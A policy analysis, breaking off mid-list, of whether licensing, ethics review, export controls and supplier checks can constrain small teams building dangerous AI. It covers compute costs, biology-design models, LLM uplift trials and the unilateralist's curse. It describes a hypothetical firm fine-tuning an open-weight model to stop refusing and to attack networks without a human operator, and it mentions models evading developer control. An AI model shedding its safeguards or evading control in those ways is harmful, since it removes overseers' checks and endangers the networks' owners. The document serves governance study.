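# Can Review and Licensing Regimes Constrain Small Teams Developing Dangerous AI Systems?

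## The question and its terms

Societies control hazardous work largely by making people ask permission first. A medical researcher needs a committee's approval before enrolling patients, and a company needs a permit before exporting certain machines. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have adopted or proposed similar controls for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for the largest developers. The question is whether these controls can also constrain a small team, meaning a few people with modest funds and no supervision who build or deploy an AI system that could do great damage.

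Small teams are hard to constrain because most controls act on institutions, which employ staff, depend on funders who can stop paying, and occupy premises that an inspector can visit. For example, *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), applies to research that a US federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The institution gives HHS, the US health department, a written promise to comply. A small privately funded team may have no institution to make that promise and no agency to receive it.

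Controls on AI have mostly relied on overseeing large data centres. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, calls the assumptions behind this approach the "Big Compute" paradigm: capable models are expensive, their makers are few and conspicuous, and the machines that train them are big enough to track. Kembery doubts that these assumptions will continue to hold. California's legislators had a similar worry when they passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most advanced models, in September 2025. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, they wrote that they wished to avoid burdening smaller companies but acknowledged that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

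### Who the team is and what counts as dangerous

In this report, a small team has one to a few dozen members, a budget no higher than the low tens of millions of dollars, and little or no outside supervision. A dangerous AI system is one that could materially help cause mass harm through weapons, cyberattacks or its own unsupervised actions.

California's SB 53 gives a sense of the scale of harm. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The statute excludes risks from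 information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, as does the word "materially" in the definition above. SB 53's definition applies only to very large models, whereas a dangerous AI system can be of any size.

A team is "poorly supervised" when nobody outside it is in a position to notice a bad decision and stop it. The term does not imply that the team has malicious aims or behaves carelessly. A poorly supervised team may be scrupulous, in which case the missing oversight does no damage. It may also be well-meaning but sloppy, skipping tests or publishing a model without asking who else will use it. An affiliation does not guarantee supervision, since He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, had a university post.

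The difference matters because a careless team will often obey a refusal, while a malicious one has to be stopped. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, makes a related distinction between malicious use, where someone intends the harm, and malfunction, where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A careless team can contribute to either, because others may misuse what it releases.

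### Compute, weights and the cheaper ways to a model

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Training means showing the program examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Many people also call such models "open source", but this is a loose use of the term because the developer usually withholds the training data and code.

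Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. For example, 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 30 days perform about 10^24 FLOP.

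A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and SB 53 sets one at 10^26, so the run just described is a tenth of the first threshold and a hundredth of the second. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability and risk, which they find harder to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold that would rise over time so that it covered only the few most advanced systems of the day.

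Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is one of two techniques that let a developer avoid most of the work of building a model. *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains that GPT-3 could only continue a piece of text, and that fine-tuning turned such a model into the conversational ChatGPT. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) mentions one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning used about twice the compute of its first training.

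The other technique is distillation, in which a cheaper "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

People disagree about whether a compute threshold should count fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons for leaving it out: the amounts of compute are usually small, and downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times, which makes the total hard to track. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, and the EU AI Act probably does too, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

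### Four routes, and who stands on each

A small team can try to train a general model, one that handles many kinds of task, from scratch. Leading general models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the team's model would be well behind them. The team would still need many specialised chips for weeks, so the firm that sells the chips, or the data centre or cloud company that rents them out, could act as a gatekeeper. But Kembery thinks online marketplaces such as Akash, which rent out computing power from many separate owners, are unlikely to verify customers in the way that ordinary cloud companies might.

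A small team can instead train a narrow scientific model, for example one that learns from biological or chemical data to predict how a molecule behaves. Such a model may need much less compute, which gives data centres less control over the team. If the training data are not public, whoever holds them can refuse access. Otherwise, there may be no other gatekeeper until someone has to order materials to turn a design into a physical object.

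A team that alters an open-weight model faces the fewest gatekeepers. The original developer decides only once, when it releases the weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that no one can recall them once they are public. Websites that host models can delete a copy, which may deter casual users, but other copies persist elsewhere. The data centre is a potential gatekeeper if the team rents chips for fine-tuning, but if the team uses its own machines there may be none.

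The remaining route is to build agents on a hosted model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human oversight. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and customers send it requests. The provider remains a gatekeeper throughout, since it can inspect requests, block some of them and close the account. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

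A team can combine hosted and open-weight models. For example, it might collect a hosted model's answers, distil them into an open-weight model and run its agents on the resulting model. The hosted model's provider could then intervene only while the team was collecting answers.

### The instruments and their enforcers

In ethics review, a committee examines planned research and can refuse or change it. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board. AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteer service, described the usual arrangement in the Federal Register (2024). It would support research covered by the rule only if the institution had promised to comply and, where the rule required review, a board had approved the work. The board could later suspend or end its approval. The board and the institution therefore enforce the rule, backed by the funder.

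A licence is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. A regulator grants it, attaches conditions and can withdraw it, and the courts punish people who go ahead without one. In AI, "licence" can also mean a private agreement, such as the one between Meta and people who download its Llama models' weights. That agreement restricts how they may use the models, and Meta is responsible for enforcing it.

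*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes something close to a true licence, under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Registration, reporting and audit duties are weaker. SB 53, for instance, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, with civil penalties for violations, but the developer needs nobody's consent to train or release a model. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

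Export controls require permission to transfer goods, software or technology to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on AI chips, and violators risk fines or prosecution. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, describes one aim of these controls as preventing the misuse of advanced models that need high-performance chips. A team that buys its chips domestically and keeps everything in the country may never be subject to these controls.

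A norm is a shared expectation of conduct. Colleagues, journals, funders and employers enforce it by withholding respect or money, while governments enforce it only after it becomes law. A norm can become law quickly. Large AI developers had begun voluntarily publishing documents that describe how they manage severe risks, and SB 53 then required such a document from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

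Supplier checks make the seller of a needed input responsible for verifying the customer or the order. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a cloud company can ask who is renting its chips. No one polices the seller unless a law requires the checks, in which case a regulator does. These instruments can also be combined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats licensing, export controls and supply-chain controls as joint means of restricting the machines that large training runs need.

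### Four conditions and one company

An instrument can constrain a particular team only if it applies to that team at some point. The analysis below uses four conditions to test for this. They were devised for this subject, and no statute contains them.

1. Coverage: does the rule apply to this team and this work?
2. Visibility: can anyone outside the team see what it is doing?
3. Dependence: does the team need something that a gatekeeper controls?
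4. Timing: does refusal or punishment come before the harm?

A hypothetical company of five people, none of whom wants to harm anyone, has private investors and sells security testing. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for three weeks on 64 rented chips in a data centre, so that the model will find and exploit weaknesses in clients' networks without a human operator. The original model tends to refuse such tasks, so the company trains it to stop refusing.

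Coverage depends on the wording of each rule. The US rules on human subjects do not obviously cover a privately funded firm that studies computer networks. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the company's three weeks of computing come to about 5 × 10^22 operations, one two-thousandth of that threshold. The statute counts a model's original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the altered model could exceed the threshold. On a plain reading, though, the duties fall on the person who used the compute. The altered model is more likely to exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is ten times lower.

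The data centre's operator knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long, but would not ordinarily know what the model is learning. According to Kembery, regulators can miss a model because it falls below a reporting threshold, because its developer fails to report it properly, or because it is in another jurisdiction. They could miss the company's model for any of these reasons, depending on the original model's size and the data centre's location.

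How much the company depends on a supplier is determined by what happens after that supplier refuses. If the data centre turns the company away, the company can try another or, if it has the money, buy its own machines. It no longer needs anything from the model's original developer. A refusal stops the project only if every practical substitute is also unavailable, so the number of suppliers matters as much as how strict each one is.

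A control must also act in time. The data centre has three weeks to refuse the project. A regulator who learns of it in the fourth week can still forbid its sale, but cannot recover the altered weights if the company has already published them or a thief has copied them. Punishment after the event meets the timing condition only to the extent that fear of it changes what the team does beforehand. Five careless people who have never heard of the rule will not fear punishment, and a malicious team may expect to escape it.

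## What a small team can build

The five-person company rented 64 chips for three weeks, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At October 2026 rental prices, that would have cost between $88,000 and $114,000. Many start-ups could afford this, but the company was only altering a model that someone else had paid to train. Training a new general model takes more compute.

### The size and price of a training run

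A chip's sustained speed is its peak rate times its utilisation, so the formula for training compute becomes:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate it achieves in practice, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. A team that runs 100 of these chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) performs:

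100 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

A training run of 216,000 chip-hours at 40% of the chips' peak speed provides about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) puts that figure at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. A team using that much compute today would get a better model than GPT-3 because training methods have improved. Reaching 40% takes some skill, and an inexperienced team that managed only 25% would get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP from the same chip-hours.

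EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026: $2.74 per chip-hour in an index of completed rentals, and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The two prices come from different data, so the difference between them means little. At these prices, the run would cost roughly $590,000 to $760,000. Some suppliers charge more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 from 1 October, which would bring the cost to about $970,000. All of these costs are well within a small team's budget.

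Rents for AI chips have been rising, which is unusual for ageing hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of the H100's generation of chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A shortage lets suppliers choose their customers, and a team with no credit history may struggle to find 100 chips at once. But suppliers have no particular reason to choose the safest customers over those who pay the most, and a shortage can end at any time.

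A richer team could attempt a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which needs about 32 times as much compute as the 100-chip run. It would have to rent some 3,250 H100s for 90 days, for about $19 million to $25 million at the October prices. The richest small teams could just about pay that. Finding a supplier with thousands of free chips would be harder, and the supplier could easily notice such a large order. The rent covers only one successful run, so the team would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

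A small team cannot keep up with the most advanced models by training from scratch. At the lower October price, renting the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which SB 53's duties begin, would cost about $190 million, and a run ten times larger would cost $1.9 billion. The largest developers have also been raising their budgets quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train deep learning models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022.

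### How fast the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of the transformer, a model design that allowed developers to spread training efficiently over many chips. A team that cannot afford to build a certain capability this year may therefore be able to build it later on the same budget.

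The best-known estimate of the rate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

The 100-chip run is 32.5 times too small for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the team has to wait ln(32.5) ÷ ln(r) years before its run is large enough.

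| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the 100-chip run is enough | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.9 | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range |
| 3 times | 3.2 | Close to their central estimate |
| 6 times | 1.9 | Slightly above the fast end of their range |
| 16 times | 1.3 | A pessimistic assumption, with no direct measurement behind it |

Some indirect evidence supports the faster rates. Gundlach and colleagues use the slowest estimate available to them, that the price of running a model of fixed ability falls ninefold a year. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 a year to better hardware, which leaves a factor of about 6.4 for everything else. However, these figures are for running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate.

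Puri looked at model size instead. He used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests to estimate how many weights a model needed to reach a given average. For an average of 35%, the number fell about tenfold in a year. Training compute did not necessarily fall tenfold too, because developers often compensate for a smaller model by training it on more text or distilling it from a larger one. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

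Distillation is the main reason to take a rate like 16 seriously, since teams that copy an existing model may improve faster than Ho and colleagues' data suggest. But distillation can only bring a team to a level that someone else has already reached.

There is also evidence that small teams benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the important innovations in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the gains that Ho and colleagues measured. Most of the rest came from innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, a team with 100 chips will have to wait longer than the table suggests.

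### Whether small developers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models, even if the largest companies keep raising their spending exponentially. Their argument depends on diminishing returns. They measure performance by loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. They take the relationship between loss (L) and training compute (C) from earlier experiments:

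L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and ten times as much compute reduces the part above 1.7 by only 30%.

They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Better algorithms and chips make each dollar about 3.9 times as effective every year for both developers. One developer keeps its budget fixed, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. With these numbers, the difference between their models' losses grows for a little over three years and peaks at about 0.20. It then shrinks to about 0.09 by the tenth year, because the richer developer has little loss left to remove while the poorer one is still improving.

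The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 in place of 0.155, the gap keeps growing for about ten years. The real-world data are also mixed. The authors found that scores had converged remarkably between the best models and those that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) to run. But when they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

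The argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so both developers approach the same limit. The authors are uncertain whether the argument holds when models learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models, because models trained in these ways can acquire skills that the text does not contain. They raise a similar doubt about contests, where a slightly better system may win most of the time. Tasks with many steps also favour the rich developer for longer, because small differences in reliability compound.

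The gap may be the wrong measure for controlling dangerous systems, because a small team does not need to match the best model in the world if a much weaker one is enough to do serious harm. Under the paper's assumptions, the $1,000 model gets better every year whether the gap grows or shrinks. The gap matters more for defence, because a defender with a much better model may be able to find and fix weaknesses before the team exploits them.

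### What small general models can already do

Puri argues in a position paper that policies aimed at large models leave serious gaps for small ones, which he defines as those with fewer than 30 billion weights. To support this, he estimated the compute needed for several kinds of digital attack, including disinformation campaigns, fraudulent emails tailored to their victims, voice-cloning scams and deepfakes. He based the size of each attack on a real case, broke the attack down into the text, images and audio an attacker would need, and measured the compute needed to generate each piece.

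Most of the attacks could run on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer chip, and US export rules covered neither. Ten of the older chips, which someone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, had more capacity than even Puri's upper estimates required. His disinformation case was a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit referendum.

A team with enough compute to generate the material could still fail to carry out a successful attack, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. He cites studies that suggest they are. In one, models with as few as seven billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified deepfake faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

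Most of these attacks would not count as mass harm in the sense used here. Fraud and deepfakes can ruin lives, and businesses lost $2.9 billion to email scams in 2023, according to FBI figures that Puri cites, but that total adds up many separate crimes. Puri's results are strong evidence that small teams can commit fraud and spread disinformation with cheap models, but much weaker evidence that the same models could help cause a single event that kills dozens of people.

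Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover small models would stop a great deal of normal research and business before it stopped the attackers. Puri measured the compute needed for five ordinary uses of AI, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and each needed more than any of the attacks. A single biomedical experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

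Puri considers the objection that compute limits still prevent attackers from operating on a large scale. He accepts this for threats such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more compute means more harm. But an attacker seeking help to design a pathogen might need very little compute, and a general model may not be the most useful tool for that purpose.

### Narrow scientific models

In 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, showed how easily a narrow scientific model could be turned to a harmful purpose. Its chemists used software that proposed new molecules and predicted their effects to look for useful drugs and avoid toxic ones. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company to speak about how others might misuse such technology. Its researchers had not seriously considered misuse before,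 so they ran an experiment in which they set the software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe the results in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' chosen threshold. They included known nerve agents that were not in the training data and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

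The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so they did not find out whether the new ones were as toxic as the software predicted. They also deliberately did not investigate whether or how anyone could make them. A weapon would also have required the ingredients, a laboratory, skilled chemists who could do the work safely, and a means of delivery. The experiment showed that a small company could list dangerous candidates in an afternoon, which is a much smaller achievement than producing a weapon.

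The experiment also revealed a weakness in oversight. The company used its own server and already had the software and the data, so no outside supplier had a chance to refuse. Nobody outside the company would have known about the experiment if the researchers had not published it.

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, which researchers use to develop medicines and enzymes. Some people worry that the models could also help someone design a more harmful toxin or virus.

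A useful biology model can take little compute to train. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, trained on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Using the training-run formula and assuming 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or a hundredth of the 100-chip run. The same compute on H100s would cost about $6,000 today. AlphaFold 2 does not design anything, but it transformed its field with less compute than the hypothetical company used to fine-tune its model.

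Design models can be larger. *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that training the largest version of ESM3, which generates proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for general models, and renting the chips at the October prices would cost between $2 million and $3 million. A small team could afford that, although few would have the expertise to train such a model well. Lawmakers could set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but one low enough to cover a model like AlphaFold 2 would also cover many ordinary university projects.

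Compute is therefore a poor basis for controlling these models, and restricting access to training data has limits too, because much of biology's sequence data is public. The remaining place to apply controls is the step where someone tries to turn a sequence into a living thing.

Turning an AI-generated design into a working virus is hard even for experts. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. This shows that an AI model can design a simple working virus, but most of the designs failed, and it took an experienced team with a well-equipped laboratory to find the ones that worked.

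### From a design to a weapon

A small team without such experience might turn to a general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for help with the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much these models help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and LLMs, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

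The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They received safety training but no task instructions or technical help from staff. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) were switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

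Only four people (5.2%) in the group with LLMs and five (6.6%) in the group without completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further in most of the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

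With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small harmful effect and a large benefit, but not a tenfold benefit.

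*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found quite different results when it tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and on one coding task the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a long written virology task, on which novices with and without LLMs performed about equally well. Together, the two studies suggest that models are much better at supplying knowledge than practical laboratory skill.

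How reassuring this is depends on who is in the team. Hong and colleagues studied novices who worked alone, but a small team could include a trained biologist, who would be better at asking the right questions and noticing wrong answers. It could also spend longer than the study's eight weeks. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials themselves. The researchers also simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine them into one continuous project. A real team would have none of these advantages and would have to avoid attracting attention.

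The models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer tools built for biology that make fewer errors with sequences and protocols. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of novices using that year's models appears to have been published. Their trial is good evidence that the general models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but it cannot rule out that newer models would give a skilled team substantial help.

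## Why the number of independent teams matters

Most small teams have neither the wish nor the ability to cause mass harm. But one exception may be enough, and an exception becomes more likely as the number of capable teams grows, even if every team means well.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

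This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the person who thinks most highly of it determines whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Their model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. The action has a true value that nobody knows, and the value is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and does not depend on anyone else's error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, let p be the chance that one agent's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. The group avoids the action only if all N agents avoid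 that mistake, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

chance that at least one agent acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which decides the outcome, gets further from it.

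The reverse problem arises when any one agent can block an action. When a project's true value is +1, each reviewer wrongly refuses it 16% of the time. If five reviewers must all approve it, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. A licensing system that gives many bodies a veto could therefore block a lot of useful work, even if each body is usually right.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to act, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting.

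One way to follow the principle is to share information and reasoning before deciding. This may not be possible if the information is itself dangerous, and people may still disagree afterwards. Another way is for each agent to require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In a version of the model where the action is equally likely to be good or bad, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. If two agents could act, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. If four could act, the threshold rises to 1.

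Agents can also set aside their private beliefs and leave the decision to the group by obeying an existing law or holding a vote. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, although the tallest person might be wrong. An ethics board or a licensing regulator similarly makes one decision that binds every team. But if each country has its own regulator, the most permissive country decides, so the curse reappears between countries.

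Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a possible drug does little harm, because later trials exist to find its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. He also argues that small companies need to worry about it less than large ones, since regulators are more likely to be able to remove a small company's products later. This reasoning does not apply to a small company that publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

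### Whether people behave this way

The model assumes that agents rely only on their own estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay on the game theory, argues that a rational agent would not. Its decision matters only if everyone else has chosen not to act, and their restraint suggests that the action is harmful. But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, their restraint reveals nothing. The essay finds an equilibrium in which agents with a favourable impression of the action take it only some of the time, and none would gain by changing strategy alone.

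Individual caution reduces the risk of harmful publication, but combining everyone's judgement can reduce it much more. Suppose 15 scientists each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper would do harm, and harmful and beneficial papers are equally common. If each scientist follows their own impression, someone publishes a harmful paper almost 99% of the time. Under the essay's formula, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, but someone still publishes the harmful paper about 43% of the time. A majority vote would reduce this to about 2%.

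*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. According to *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, a prize is in one of two boxes, and each player privately receives a clue with a stated chance of being right. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B. A player should therefore choose B only on a strong clue, and the larger the group, the stronger the clue should be.

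Lewis and colleagues found that people usually acted too readily, often when acting looked only slightly better than the alternative. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful when few others could act and they knew the stakes were high. These findings suggest that a regulator would benefit from keeping the number of capable teams low and making sure those teams understand the danger, although scenarios and games cannot show how often real AI teams would act.

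### The cost of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that conformity might have prevented a great deal of progress. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, takes this objection further. It adds the examples of Galileo, whom the Church told to stop promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Ignaz Semmelweis, whose fellow doctors resisted his advice to wash their hands. The essay argues that people who think differently already risk losing funding, promotion and friends, so giving them another reason to conform would slow progress in most fields. It recommends that people who want to stop a project give evidence of the specific harm it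 would do.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which led to a plague of them. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse may have been a useful correction, whereas modern science rewards originality.

The objection is much stronger against a general rule for research than against a narrow rule for irreversible and extremely harmful actions. If Galileo had kept quiet, someone else could have made the same case later. Waiting to release a model also loses time, but a team cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

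### What partial deterrence achieves

The formula applies to any cause of harm, including carelessness and malice. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a given period. A control regime that deters nine in ten of the teams that would have caused such harm reduces p to 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities.

| Number of teams | Chance of at least one harmful act, p = 1% | The same chance, p = 0.1% |
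|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

With 500 teams, the regime reduces the expected number of harmful acts from 5 to 0.5. If each act does limited damage, as most cyberattacks do, the regime prevents 90% of the damage. But if a single act would be catastrophic, a 39% chance of catastrophe remains. If the period is a year and nothing else changes, that chance rises to 92% over five years. Partial deterrence then mainly delays the catastrophe, which helps only if people use the time to build defences.

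If falling costs allow 5,000 teams to build what 500 could before, the chance returns to 99% even with the regime in place. A regime can also reduce the number of capable teams, for example by restricting access to a needed input. Reducing that number from 500 to 50 has about the same effect as deterring nine teams in ten, and doing both would lower the chance to 5%.

These figures assume that the teams are independent. If all 500 made the same decision, the chance of any harm would be only 1%, but if harm did occur, all 500 would cause it at once. Real AI teams are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and often start from the same open-weight models. The chance that at least one acts is therefore probably lower than in the table, but a mistake about a popular model could lead many teams to do harm together.

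The table also treats every team as equally dangerous. If five of the 500 are determined to do harm and the other 495 are harmless, the average risk per team is still 1%, but harm is certain unless the regime stops all five. A regime that deters most careless teams may have little effect on determined ones.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if a small group could devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey (harmful or mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Applied to small groups, the argument has four premises:

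1. If technology keeps developing, it will eventually make mass destruction easy enough for small groups.
2. States cannot monitor and intercept people well enough to stop every such group.
3. States cannot reliably solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.
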